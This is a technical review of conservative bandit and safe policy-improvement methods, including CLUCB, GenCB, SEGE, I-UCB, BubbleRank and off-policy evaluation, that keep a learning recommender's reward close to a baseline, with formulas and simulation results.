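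The learner's possible shortfall grows more slowly than the baseline's total reward. The learner always picks the choice with the highest upper bound on its reward, and as long as the confidence set is valid, that bound is at least as high as the baseline's true reward. A choice can then fall below the baseline by no more than the uncertainty in its own reward. This uncertainty shrinks as data come in, and over *m* choices it adds up to roughly √*m* times a logarithm. The baseline's total grows in proportion to the number of visits, provided that the baseline earns at least some minimum *r* on each visit. Eventually the possible shortfall is so small relative to this total that the check always succeeds.

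The maximum number of returns is

1 + 114*d*²(*B*√λ + σ)²/(α*r*(Δ + α*r*)) × [log(62*d*(*B*√λ + σ)/(√δ(Δ + α*r*)))]².

Here σ is the noise level, *B* is the greatest possible length of the weight vector, λ is the strength of the pull towards zero, and Δ is the smallest gap between the best choice and the baseline's. The limit is finite but can be very large. For example, it is about 90 million returns to the baseline with four features, a baseline that always earns at least 0.5, a gap of at least 0.1, a tolerance of 10%, a δ of 5%, and a value of 1 for *B*, λ and σ. CLUCB's regret is that of ordinary linear UCB, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, plus a constant for these returns.

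In simulation, CLUCB stopped returning to the baseline much sooner. Kazerouni and colleagues created 100 options with four features each, drew the features and weights at random, and used the tenth-best option as the baseline. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. CLUCB's regret per round was flat at first, while it followed the baseline, then fell towards that of linear UCB. The fall came earlier when the tolerance was larger. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB stayed within the limit at every tolerance tested, while linear UCB broke it in many rounds, especially when the tolerance was small.

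The simulation used δ = 0.001. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked whether this was the chance of failure in each round or over the whole run. The reviewer pointed out that if it applied to each round separately, a failure somewhere in 40,000 rounds would be almost certain. The published version states that the guarantee covers all rounds together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in every confidence set, and CLUCB then never breaks the limit.

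### When the baseline's reward is unknown

Wu and colleagues adapt Conservative UCB to an unknown baseline reward by giving the default its own confidence interval and changing the budget calculation. The default's reward counts toward both the total earned, through the rounds it handled, and the minimum required, which covers all rounds, so most of it cancels. By round 100, for example, the minimum is 90 times the default's average reward. If the default has handled 80 rounds, it has already supplied 80 times that average, and the algorithm needs an upper bound on the default's reward only to calculate the remaining 10 times.

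If the learner must earn at least 90% of the default's expected total reward, nine rounds of the default allow one trial in round ten, even when the default's average reward is unknown. Whatever that average is, the nine rounds already meet the minimum for all ten. The 95% rule that Zhu and Kveton describe works for the same reason. Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of the same order as when the default's reward is known, and in their simulation the algorithm did only slightly worse when it had to learn that reward.

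CLUCB2, Kazerouni and colleagues' version for an unknown baseline reward, rearranges the limit in a similar way. The rewards from the learner's own choices, plus α times the baseline's rewards on the visits it handled, must be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned on the learner's visits. CLUCB2 experiments only if the lowest plausible value of that total is at least as large as the highest plausible value of the required amount. Unlike CLUCB, it also learns from the visits the baseline handled.

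CLUCB2's regret still grows at the same rate over time, but its constant for returning to the baseline is larger. The constant is proportional to 1/(α*r*)², compared with 1/(α*r*(Δ + α*r*)) for CLUCB. When α*r* is 0.05 and the gap Δ is 0.1, it is three times as large, before differences in the other factors. Another NIPS reviewer asked for simulations of CLUCB2 because it suits a more realistic situation, but the published paper has none.

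Cheng's simulation also included a check based on CLUCB2's, along with two versions of the check that bounds the difference between the candidate and the baseline. One version records the worst case for each decision at the time of the decision and never revises that record. The other also re-estimates the whole record with the latest data and keeps the better result. Each of the 256 runs lasted 200 rounds.

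| Check | Rounds on the baseline, varied past data | Reward relative to the baseline | Rounds on the baseline, baseline-only past data | Reward relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on CLUCB2 | 81.6% | 1.012 | 83.8% | 1.003 |
| Difference, never revised | 19.4% | 1.056 | 91.8% | 1.001 |
| Difference, re-estimated | 0.5% | 1.061 | 12.1% | 1.019 |
| None | 0% | 1.061 | 0% | 1.027 |

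When the past data covered only the baseline, bounding the difference did not help unless the algorithm also re-estimated its earlier decisions. It had made the first of these with little information about the other options, so its estimates for them were pessimistic, and without revision they stayed in the budget permanently. No algorithm with a check broke the limit in any run, while the one without a check broke it in 16.4% of the runs with baseline-only data.

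The options in this test earned between 91% and 109% of the baseline's reward, so even the worst was only 4 percentage points below the 95% minimum. This makes it easier to design a check that allows almost constant experiments than it would be for a shop where a bad choice may sell nothing.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ only if the confidence bounds are valid. The service has to supply CLUCB with limits on the reward noise and the size of the weights. If it sets either limit too low, the confidence set is too small and may not contain the true weights. The algorithm will then run experiments that risk taking its total reward below the permitted level, and its own check will not detect the mistake.

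The reward model must also be correct. Suppose phone users prefer short videos and computer users prefer long ones. A linear model with one weight for device and another for length cannot represent this, because a given length adds the same amount to the predicted reward on every device. More data will then narrow the confidence set around the wrong weights. The designers can add a feature for the combination of device and length, but only if they realize it is needed.

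Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, extend the approach beyond linear models to any prediction method with a known limit on its total error, including certain neural networks. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost may be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's. The simpler of their two algorithms, C-SquareCB, predicts the cost of each option and draws one at random, with lower probabilities for options whose predicted cost is further above the lowest. It then adds up the predicted costs of its own choices, the known costs of the baseline's choices and a margin for prediction error. If the sum exceeds the limit, it uses the baseline's choice instead.

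Even with a neural network, the true cost function must be one that the model can represent, although that includes far more functions than a linear model can represent. With a neural network, the regret from returning to the baseline may also grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas CLUCB's is constant.

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six public classification datasets. The learner guessed the class of each example, with a loss of 0.01 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the baseline always guessed the same class. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative version of linear UCB. This baseline was weak. With ten equally common classes, its average loss would be about 0.90, and a learner that was wrong every time would exceed that by only 11%. As a baseline, a company's tuned system would leave much less room for mistakes.

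Finally, the rewards must be stable. Conservative UCB assumes that each option's average never changes, and CLUCB assumes the same of its weights, so both give old results as much weight as recent ones. Wu and colleagues also give a version in which the alternatives' rewards may change arbitrarily, even as if an opponent chose them to do the most damage, though the default's reward must still be constant. This version measures its budget in rewards received and runs a bandit algorithm designed for such conditions whenever the budget allows. In their bound, the extra loss due to caution rises from the order of *KL*/(αμ₀) to *KL*²/(αμ₀)², which is at least 20 times as large in the running example. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

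### Staying with the baseline too long

Garcelon and colleagues argue that Conservative UCB (CUCB) and CLUCB are often much too cautious. To find out why, they simulated a version of CUCB that was given its true budget instead of having to estimate it. This version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while regular CUCB had much higher regret. In that simulation, therefore, the limit itself added very little regret, and most of the increase came from underestimating the budget.

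CUCB subtracts a margin from each option's average reward and adds up the results, as if all its estimates could be too high at once. But the luck in individual rewards largely cancels out over many rounds, so Garcelon and colleagues instead add up the rewards the learner has actually received and subtract one margin from the total. They still use a lower bound for the next choice, since its reward isn't known yet.

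Suppose the learner has tried each of the four alternatives in Wu and colleagues' simulation 100 times and has received a total reward of 180, as the alternatives' averages predict. With a δ of 5% and the simpler margin formula, the lower bound for each alternative is still zero, so CUCB counts no reward from the 400 trials. Garcelon and colleagues instead subtract a margin of about 124 from the total, which leaves 56. The default adds 0.05 to the budget per round, so it would need more than 1,100 rounds to add that much. The advantage of Garcelon and colleagues' method grows with the number of options, or with the number of features in the linear case, because its margin doesn't depend on either.

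The other remedy changes what the learner does when its favourite option fails the check. CUCB and CLUCB return to the baseline, although another option might pass and be worth learning about. Wu and colleagues had suggested showing the option with the highest lower bound. Garcelon and colleagues point out that this builds up the budget faster but may teach the learner little. Their algorithm checks every option and, among those that pass, shows the one with the highest upper bound. It uses the baseline only if none of the passing options could plausibly beat the baseline. In a linear simulation with the third-best option as the baseline, the algorithm showed something other than its favourite or the baseline in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds.

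Garcelon and colleagues named the resulting algorithm CLUCB2, but Kazerouni and colleagues use the same name for a different algorithm, which handles an unknown baseline reward. Garcelon and colleagues' CLUCB2 assumes that the baseline's reward is known, although they note that the same kind of change would let it learn that reward. The version without features is called CUCB2.

The researchers could not prove that CUCB2's changes to CUCB lower the order of the regret, so their evidence for the improvement comes from simulations. In one set, they created 70 problems, each with ten options whose average rewards lay between 0.25 and 0.75. The fourth-best option was the baseline, and the tolerance was 5%. They ran each problem 40 times for a million rounds and reported results for the problem where CUCB2 had the smallest advantage over CUCB. Even on that problem, using the received rewards cut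 regret by 43%, the new way of choosing options cut it by 12%, and both together cut it by more than 51%.

In 70 linear problems with 30 options and 100 features, the smallest improvement over CLUCB was 38%. In the problem with that result, nearly all of the improvement came from the new way of choosing options. Using the received rewards helped on average but made little difference there.

The test closest to a real service used Jester, a public collection of joke ratings. Garcelon and colleagues took 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and described each joke by 35 features extracted from the ratings. The learner had to learn one new user's taste over 100,000 rounds, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and a tolerance of only 1%. Averaged over 100 users, CLUCB2's regret was less than half of CLUCB's. This was still a simulation, with far more rounds than a real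 user would complete. The program generated each new rating from the fitted linear model plus random noise, so the learner's model of the user was correct by construction.

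## Stricter and looser limits: checkpoints, single visits and lists

A limit on the learner's running total protects the company's revenue, but it allows very bad choices for individual visitors. In the earlier example, the default page averages 0.5 per visit and the tolerance is 10%, so after 9,000 visits on the default the exploration budget is 450. An option that earns nothing uses up 0.45 per visit, so the learner may show it to the next 1,000 visitors in a row. A successful learner has even more freedom. If it has shown an option averaging 0.6 for 10,000 visits, its budget is 1,500, enough to show the worthless option to 3,333 visitors. A bandit algorithm would normally drop a worthless option sooner, but the limit does not require it to.

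Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, point out that one very bad film recommendation can change how a customer sees the whole streaming service, and good recommendations to other customers don't undo that.

A tighter limit on total loss makes very bad visits rarer, but each one can be just as bad. The algorithm in *Prudent-Banker* (2026) aims to keep its total loss against the baseline roughly constant however long it runs, even when rewards arrive late, but a single visitor can still get a worthless page without the total exceeding that limit.

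### Testing the limit at checkpoints

Garcelon and colleagues also consider the usual limit too strict, because a manager is more likely to look at the results every few days than after every visit. They therefore test the running total only once every *T* visits. Between tests, the learner may fall below the minimum if it can recover by the next one.

Before each experiment, the algorithm works out whether the learner would still pass the next checkpoint if it showed the baseline on all the visits after this one. Each of those visits would add at least α*r* to the budget, where *r* is the least that the baseline earns on average in any context. The learner may go ahead if

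lowest plausible budget after the experiment + α*r* × visits left before the checkpoint ≥ 0.

Suppose the default always averages 0.5 per visit, the tolerance is 10% and there is a checkpoint every 1,000 visits. The learner can start experimenting on the first visit. Even if its first 100 experiments earn nothing, the default will earn 450 on the other 900 visits, which is exactly the minimum. Under the usual limit, the learner could still run 100 experiments that earn nothing in 1,000 visits, but it would need nine default visits before each one. With checkpoints, it can run all 100 first and use the results for the rest of the period.

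Caution adds less regret as *T* grows. The number of worthless trials that the learner can make at the start without breaking the limit is proportional to *T*, while its possible shortfall grows only roughly as the square root of *T*. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the term for caution disappears from Garcelon and colleagues' regret bound, leaving only the regret of ordinary linear UCB. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' proof that caution makes some regret unavoidable, because over so many visits the ordinary regret is already larger than that amount. With four features and the values used earlier to calculate CLUCB's maximum number of returns, the checkpoints would have to be more than a billion visits apart.

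In simulation, much shorter gaps between checkpoints helped. Garcelon and colleagues ran their algorithm for 20,000 rounds with 15 different spacings, from a checkpoint every round to a single one at the end. The further apart the checkpoints were, the closer the algorithm's regret came to that of ordinary UCB. Some difference remained even with a single checkpoint, because the algorithm still used pessimistic estimates to reject options. Spacing out the checkpoints helped less when the baseline was strong. On the Jester joke ratings, they placed checkpoints after every 5%, 10% or 12% of the run and saw the same trend.

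The learner needs some information about the schedule of checks. If the manager checks at irregular times but always leaves a minimum gap between checks, the learner can use that gap as *T*. If the manager may check at any moment, the learner must be within the limit after every visit, which is the original rule.

Checkpoints give visitors less protection than the original limit. In the example, the first 100 visitors of the period could all see worthless pages, and the manager would still find nothing wrong at the end.

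### A limit on every visit

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) sets a stricter limit, requiring every choice to have an expected reward above a fixed minimum, with high probability. Its main example is a clinical trial, where it would be unethical to give a patient a treatment that may make them worse. Moradipari and colleagues set the minimum at (1 − α) times the baseline's expected reward on the same visit, where α is the tolerance. If the baseline's expected reward is 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%, every choice must have an expected reward of at least 0.45. A learner that meets this limit on every visit also meets the limit on total reward.

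Zonlex has no data on its alternative pages, so their lower confidence bounds are zero. A limit on totals would still let it try one of them after nine default visits. A per-visit limit doesn't count earlier visits, so Zonlex would show the default forever and never learn about the alternatives.

#### Blending the baseline with something random

The solution is to change the baseline's choice only slightly. Suppose that each choice is a set of numbers, such as the space a page gives to each kind of product, and that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner can then show the visitor

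(1 − ρ) × the baseline's choice + ρ × a random choice,

where ρ is the share of the random part. Because the reward is linear, it blends in the same proportions. If the random part can earn no less than −*S*, and the baseline earns *r*, the blend earns at least (1 − ρ)*r* − ρ*S*. This is at or above the minimum of (1 − α)*r* as long as

ρ ≤ α*r*/(*r* + *S*).

With *r* = 0.5, *S* = 1 and a tolerance of 10%, the random part can be up to 3.3% of the blend. The learner can check that this blend is acceptable using only the baseline's reward and a limit on how bad the random part can be, so it needs no data on other choices.

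Each blend shifts the features a little in a random direction, and over many visits the resulting differences in reward reveal the weights. Learning is slow because the information gained grows with the square of the shift. A blend that is 3.3% random provides about 1/900 of the information a fully random choice would.

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), estimates the weights from all its data and finds the choice that would be best if the estimate were right. It shows this choice if the lower confidence bound on its reward is above the minimum and the data cover every direction well enough. Otherwise it shows a blend, with the baseline as the main part at first. SEGE replaces the baseline in the blend with another choice once that choice's lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's known reward.

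Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB in 250 simulated runs with two features and a minimum of 80% of the baseline's reward. SEGE kept every choice above the minimum in every run, while CLUCB, which applies the minimum only to total reward, made choices below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, but its growth slowed as SEGE needed fewer blends.

The proof for SEGE requires the permitted choices to form an ellipsoid. Moradipari and colleagues allow any convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its members. Their Thompson sampling version, SCLTS, also has a much lower proven limit on the number of blends over a long run. That limit grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, while SEGE's grows with the square root. From 10,000 visits to a million, the logarithm rises by half and the square root rises tenfold. But SCLTS's limit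 is also proportional to 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerance α makes the limit 16 times as large.

In one simulation, the baseline earned 0.5 and the tolerance was 20%, so the minimum was 0.4. The early blends earned about 0.475, well above that minimum. The formula for ρ is cautious because it assumes the random part is always as bad as possible.

SCLTS2, a variant of the algorithm for when the baseline's reward is unknown, compares the candidate's lowest plausible reward with (1 − α) times the baseline's highest plausible reward. This multiplies the main term in the limit on the number of blends by (2 − α)², or about 3.6 when the tolerance α is 10%. The service must still know a positive lower bound on the baseline's reward.

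Most recommendations can't be blended. A shop can give shoes 3% more space, but a streaming service can't show one visitor a mixture of two films. Showing the second film to 3% of visitors wouldn't help either, because each of those visitors would get only the second film. Moradipari and colleagues' example of the bad film recommendation therefore explains why a per-visit limit matters better than it illustrates their method.

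#### Sharing data between tasks

A service with several related learning tasks can shorten the slow early phase by sharing data between them. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) assumes that each task has its own weights on *d* features, but that these weights are all combinations of the same *r* underlying patterns. In the first stage, every task uses blends, and the algorithm estimates the patterns from the combined data. After that, each task takes the choice that looks best. The algorithm no longer checks each choice, and relies instead on a proof that the estimates are accurate enough given enough data.

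With *M* tasks and *N* visits per task, regret is on the order of √(*rNM*), compared with *dM*√*N* for learning each task separately. For 100 tasks, 100 features and two patterns, that is 14√*N* instead of 10,000√*N*, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations and a test based on MovieLens film ratings, the algorithm never broke the per-visit limit and had lower regret than SCLTS run separately on each task. Two methods that did not account for the limit broke it many times.

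These tests were easy in two respects. The noise in the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with about 0.22 for clicks on a page with a 5% click rate. In the MovieLens test, all tasks had identical weights, the best possible case for sharing data.

Lin and Moothedath still assume that the learner knows the baseline's reward on every visit, although they argue that known upper and lower bounds on it would be enough. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) makes the same assumption for a network of learners that must all take the same action. It applies the per-visit limit to their average reward, so an action can pass even if it is very bad for one learner.

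### A limit on the rewards received

A start-up has to make its debt payments from money it has actually received, however high its expected reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* therefore applies its limit to the total reward actually received, and its algorithm keeps to that limit with certainty, with no failure probability δ.

The algorithm, GenCB, adds a check to any standard bandit algorithm. Before each experiment, it calculates whether the total received so far would still meet the minimum if the experiment earned nothing. If so, the bandit algorithm chooses what to show. Otherwise the visitor sees the default.

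Suppose the default always yields a reward of exactly 0.5, the tolerance is 10%, and a trial yields either 0 or 1. The learner can make its first trial after nine default visits. If that trial yields 0, the learner needs nine more default visits before the next one. If it yields 1, the budget rises to 1.0, which is enough for two more trials even if both yield 0.

The limit applies to the rewards received, so the check needs no confidence bounds or safety margin. In simulations with 24 to 144 options, GenCB had lower regret than Conservative UCB. GenCB's expected regret from returning to the default stays below a constant however long it runs.

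The certainty depends on the default having a fixed, known reward, although a reward that varies within a known range above zero would also work. A bank deposit qualifies, and so might an advertising space sold for a guaranteed fee. A page that earns money per click does not qualify, because any visit may earn nothing. Visitors are no better protected than under a limit on expected totals, since the learner can still build up a surplus of reward and then make a very bad choice.

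### Replacing one film at a time

A list can combine baseline choices with new ones even when the individual items can't be blended. A service that recommends ten films can keep nine familiar ones and try out one new one. This also works with only two items. Deb and colleagues score each pair by its better item, so a pair that includes the baseline item can't score below the baseline. In one of their simulations, the safeguarded learner's total was always at least 1.4% above the baseline's, but its regret was 2.69 times that of a learner without a safeguard.

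Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, point out a weakness of A/B tests. If 10% of visitors see a new algorithm's list of ten films, each of them may get ten bad ones. Putting one new film into every visitor's list would test the same number of films without giving anyone a wholly bad list. They cite a user study by Schnabel and colleagues that recommends mixing a little exploration into every list.

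Their constraint compares the lists item by item. It must be possible to pair each film shown with a different film from the default list so that at most a fraction α of the films shown are less attractive than their partners. Katariya and colleagues set α to 1/*K*, where *K* is the length of the list, so at most one film in a list of ten may be less attractive than its partner.

This constraint limits the number of worse films but not how much worse they are. If all ten default films are equally attractive, replacing one with a worthless film reduces the list's value by 10%. But if one hit attracts half of all visitors and each of the other nine films attracts 5%, the list gets an average of 0.95 clicks per visitor. Replacing the hit with a worthless film reduces this to 0.45, so the list loses more than half its value but still satisfies the constraint.

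#### How I-UCB builds its lists

The algorithm, I-UCB (Interleaving Upper Confidence Bound), works in rounds of *K* visits:

1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound for the attractiveness of every film.
2. It makes a list of candidates, the *K* films with the highest upper bounds.
3. It updates the baseline list. Films from the original default count at their known average, or at their upper bound if the average is unknown. All other films count at their lower bound. The *K* films with the highest values form the new baseline list.
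4. On each of the next *K* visits, it shows the baseline list with a different film replaced by one of the candidates.

The third step lets the baseline list improve. If nine of the original films always stayed, the learner could never reach the best list. A new film joins the baseline list only when even its pessimistic estimate beats the film it replaces, so with high probability the list never gets worse.

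I-UCB needs *K* visits to test a list of candidates that an unrestricted learner could show to a single visitor, so its regret bound has an extra factor of *K* − 1, which is 9 for a list of ten. If the action space allows the learner to replace several films at once, the factor falls to about *K*(1 − α), or 5 when half of the list may be worse.

#### The film experiment

Katariya and colleagues tested I-UCB on MovieLens data from about 6,000 users. They chose 200 films by taking the 20 most popular from each of ten genres, leaving out films already chosen for another genre. For each visit, the program drew a user at random and counted a film as attractive if that user had rated it, even if the rating was bad. The learner had to find the list of ten films with the highest expected number of attractive films.

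In the first version of the task, any ten films could form a list, and the default list held the 11th to 20th most attractive. In the second, the list needed one film from each genre, and the default was the second most attractive film in each. I-UCB met the constraint on every visit in both versions. OMM, a similar learner without the constraint, had the lowest regret but broke it more than 16,000 times in the first version and 158,000 times in the second, about one list in three. I-UCB's regret was less than nine times OMM's, as the theory predicts, and was higher when I-UCB had to learn how attractive the default films were.

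The experiment assumes that the learner finds out whether each of the ten films attracted the user, wherever the film stood in the list. On a real page, people often don't look at the lower positions, so a missing click there is weak evidence that the film is unattractive. Katariya and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

### Swapping neighbours in a ranking

*BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) deals with position directly. It starts from the ranking that the service's existing system produces, typically 10 to 20 items, and tries to improve the order. It resembles bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

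BubbleRank pairs the items in positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on during one visit, and those in positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on during the next. If it hasn't yet determined which item in a pair is more attractive, it puts the two in random order so that neither has a lasting advantage from its position. The algorithm learns from a pair only when the visitor clicks on exactly one of the two items. After *m* such visits, it fixes the order permanently if one item is ahead by more than 2√(*m* log(1/δ)) clicks.

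Li and colleagues' analysis sets δ to one divided by the fourth power of the number of visits. With that setting and a million visits, if the lower item wins 60% of the clicks that count, BubbleRank needs about 5,500 of those clicks before it moves the item up permanently.

The safety guarantee limits how many pairs of items a displayed list can put in the wrong order. Each item appears at most one place from its position in the current base list, and with high probability every permanent swap corrects a mistake. A displayed list of *K* items therefore has at most *K*/2 more wrongly ordered pairs than the original ranking. For ten items, that is at most five more of the 45 possible pairs, with a probability of at least 1 − 100/*n* over *n* visits.

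A swap usually loses few clicks, because both items stay on the list. Suppose everyone looks at the first position and 80% look at the second, and that 10% of the people who see the better item click on it, compared with 2% for the other item. The two positions then bring 0.116 clicks per visit in the right order and 0.1 in the wrong order, a loss of 14%. Replacing the better item with one that nobody clicks on would lose at least 83%.

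BubbleRank also benefits from a good initial ranking. Its regret bound is proportional to *K* − 1 plus twice the number of wrongly ordered pairs in that ranking. With ten items, that factor is 9 for a perfect ranking and 99 for a completely reversed one. In experiments on a large set of real search clicks, Li and colleagues found that better initial rankings led to lower regret and the displayed lists stayed safe.

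BubbleRank is slow when the best items start near the bottom of the list, because they can rise only one place at a time and must first get clicks where few people look. Li and colleagues observed higher regret in such cases. The algorithm also learns a separate order for each search query. Its basic version can't add items that the existing system left out, but Li and colleagues outline an extension that can.

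### The limits compared

| Limit | Whom it protects | What it assumes | What it costs in learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, after every visit | The company, at all times | Valid confidence bounds and a baseline reward that the learner knows or can estimate | A long early phase mostly on the baseline |
| Expected total, at checkpoints | The company, when it checks | The same, plus a known minimum time between checkpoints | Less as checkpoints move further apart |
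| Expected reward on every visit | Each visitor, if the reward model is right | Choices that blend, linear rewards, and a known baseline reward or limits on it | A slow start, especially with a small tolerance |
| Total reward received | The company's cash, with certainty | A default that always pays something | A constant amount of extra regret |
| One new item per list | Each visitor, against a wholly bad list | Feedback on every item, whatever its position | Up to *K* − 1 times the regret |
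| Swaps between neighbours | Each visitor, against a badly ordered list | An existing list with the right items, and more attention to higher positions | Slow progress for good items that start low |

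## Deciding from logs whether to replace the baseline

The algorithms described so far experiment on live visitors. A service can also train a new policy on its existing logs, estimate how much reward the policy would earn, and decide whether to deploy it before any visitor sees it. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes periodic deployment after a successful evaluation on held-out data as common practice in industry. If the evaluation catches a bad policy, the service has wasted only computing time.

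The logs contain rewards only for what the old system showed, but the new policy would often show something else. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy collected.

### Reweighting past clicks

Suppose a page has room for one of two items. On each visit, the old system chooses at random, with a 90% probability of showing item A and a 10% probability of showing item B. These probabilities are the *propensities* of the logged choices. Over 10,000 visits, A gets 450 clicks from 9,000 displays and B gets 80 clicks from 1,000, so the old system's click rate is 5.3%. The service is considering a policy that would show A on 10% of visits and B on 90%.

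*Importance weighting* multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of making that choice, divided by the propensity. A click on B counts as 0.9/0.1 = 9 clicks, because the new policy would show B nine times as often. A click on A counts as 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The weighted clicks total 770, or 7.7% of visits, which is what the new policy would get if A's and B's click rates stayed at 5% and 8%.

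With only two items, the service could have worked this out from the two click rates. Weighting becomes useful when the probabilities depend on the visitor and hardly any two visits have the same context. It requires only the two probabilities for each logged choice, not a model of what each visitor likes.

The estimate becomes unstable when the old system rarely made the choices that the new policy favours. In the example, its standard error is 0.8 percentage points. If the old system had shown B on only 1% of visits, the log would contain about 100 displays of B and 8 clicks on it, each with a weight of 90. The estimate would still be 7.7% on average, but its standard error would be 2.5 points, and one extra click on B would raise the estimate by 0.9 points.

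Weights grow even faster when a reward depends on a series of choices, because the algorithm multiplies the weights for each choice. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is 1,024. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a result that the data needed for such methods grow exponentially with the length of the series.

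### Deploy or keep

A service that deployed every policy with a promising estimate would often deploy a lucky one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore require a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value to reach a threshold that the service has chosen. For *n* weighted rewards, the bound is

*m* − *s*√(2 ln(2/δ)/*n*) − 7*c* ln(2/δ)/(3(*n* − 1)).

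Before calculating the lower bound, the algorithm caps every weighted reward at *c*. The capped rewards have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Capping can only lower the mean, so the lower bound remains valid, and it shrinks both margins subtracted from the mean. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose *c*.

With a δ of 5% and 10,000 visits, the bound for the policy that favours B is 4.7%. This is below the old system's 5.3%, so the service keeps the old system even though the new policy would perform 45% better. The new policy passes after about 14,000 visits, or about 120,000 if the old system shows B on only 1% of visits.

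The full procedure has three steps:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the logged data and searches them for a candidate. Among the policies that it expects to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated value.
2. It calculates the candidate's lower bound from the other four-fifths.
3. If the bound is at or above the threshold, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, and the service keeps the baseline.

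The chance that this procedure returns a policy below the threshold is at most δ. Thomas and colleagues also tried two less cautious bounds, from a t-test and from the bootstrap, which need less data but rely on approximations. The bounds were tested in 100,000 trials on artificial data with a few very large values, of the kind importance weighting tends to produce. With δ set to 5%, about 5,000 errors would have been acceptable, but the formula's bound was never too high. The bootstrap's error rate was close to 5%. The formula is therefore safe but needs more data than an error rate of δ would require.

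Their digital-marketing experiment used data from a Fortune 20 company, whose policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page. The threshold was the estimated performance of the initial policy, with a δ of 5%. The algorithm repeatedly collected new simulated visits with the best policy it had accepted so far and then looked for a better one. It needed the fewest visits with the bootstrap and the most with the formula. In 10 trials, it never accepted a policy worse than the threshold.

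Ten trials are weak evidence of safety, because if each had a 5% chance of an error, all ten would be error-free 60% of the time. The version in the experiment also reused old test data to help choose later candidates, which breaks the first step's separation between the data used to choose a candidate and the data used to test it. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the caution built into the formula.

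### Comparing the two policies' bounds

Thomas and colleagues treat the threshold as an exact number. Jagerman and colleagues' Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) also allows for uncertainty about the current policy. After every visit, it updates a candidate policy and calculates bounds on the performance of both. It deploys the candidate once the candidate's lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound. From then on, the log records the new policy's choices, including some the baseline would rarely have made, so later candidates have more to learn from.

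According to the proof, SEA has a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% in the experiments, of avoiding a worse policy at any one time. This formal guarantee is weaker than it appears, for two reasons. The probability applies to each moment separately, although SEA makes a new decision after every visit. SEA also trains and tests its candidate on the same log, but *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* points out that this kind of bound requires test data that did not influence the policy.

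SEA never fell below the baseline in tests on text classification and on search rankings with simulated clicks. But when simulated users clicked almost at random, it made no progress on any of the three ranking datasets, even after 10 million rounds. An online learner without a safeguard improved considerably on two of those datasets but ended up below the baseline on the third.

Jagerman and colleagues also ran SEA without confidence bounds, so that it deployed a candidate as soon as its estimated reward was higher. This version was just as safe in every test and often improved sooner. On one ranking dataset with noise-free clicks, its gain after 100,000 rounds was twice SEA's. The baselines were easy to beat, though, because the researchers had trained them on only 1% of the classification data and 0.1% of the ranking data. With a well-tuned baseline, more candidates would be worse, and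 the bounds would probably matter more.

A test that compares the new policy's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound can also reject a policy that is certain to be better. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the new policy makes a better first decision and then faces the same unknown event as the baseline. The new policy earns 11 if the event goes well and −9 if it goes badly, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases, but the test compares its worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and keeps the baseline. Cheng's check for online learners avoids this mistake by bounding the difference between the two options.

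### Combining the old and new policies

The tests above accept or reject a policy as a whole, but a new policy may be clearly better for frequent customers, about whom the service has a lot of data, and risky for everyone else. Petrik and colleagues want to use the new policy where the data support it and the baseline elsewhere.

Their method covers cases where each choice affects what happens next. It uses the logs to model how customers move between situations, or *states*, and sets a limit on the model's error for each choice in each state. Many different models fit within those limits. The method looks for the policy π that achieves

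max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)],

where ξ is one of the plausible models, π_B is the baseline and ρ is the total reward. It thus compares both policies under the same model and makes the smallest advantage as large as possible. The baseline's advantage over itself is zero, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true behaviour is among the plausible models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Their approximation assumes that the model makes no errors about the baseline's choices, which they consider reasonable because most of the data usually come from the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no formal proof, and that the assumption removes all uncertainty if the baseline makes each possible choice at least some of the time.

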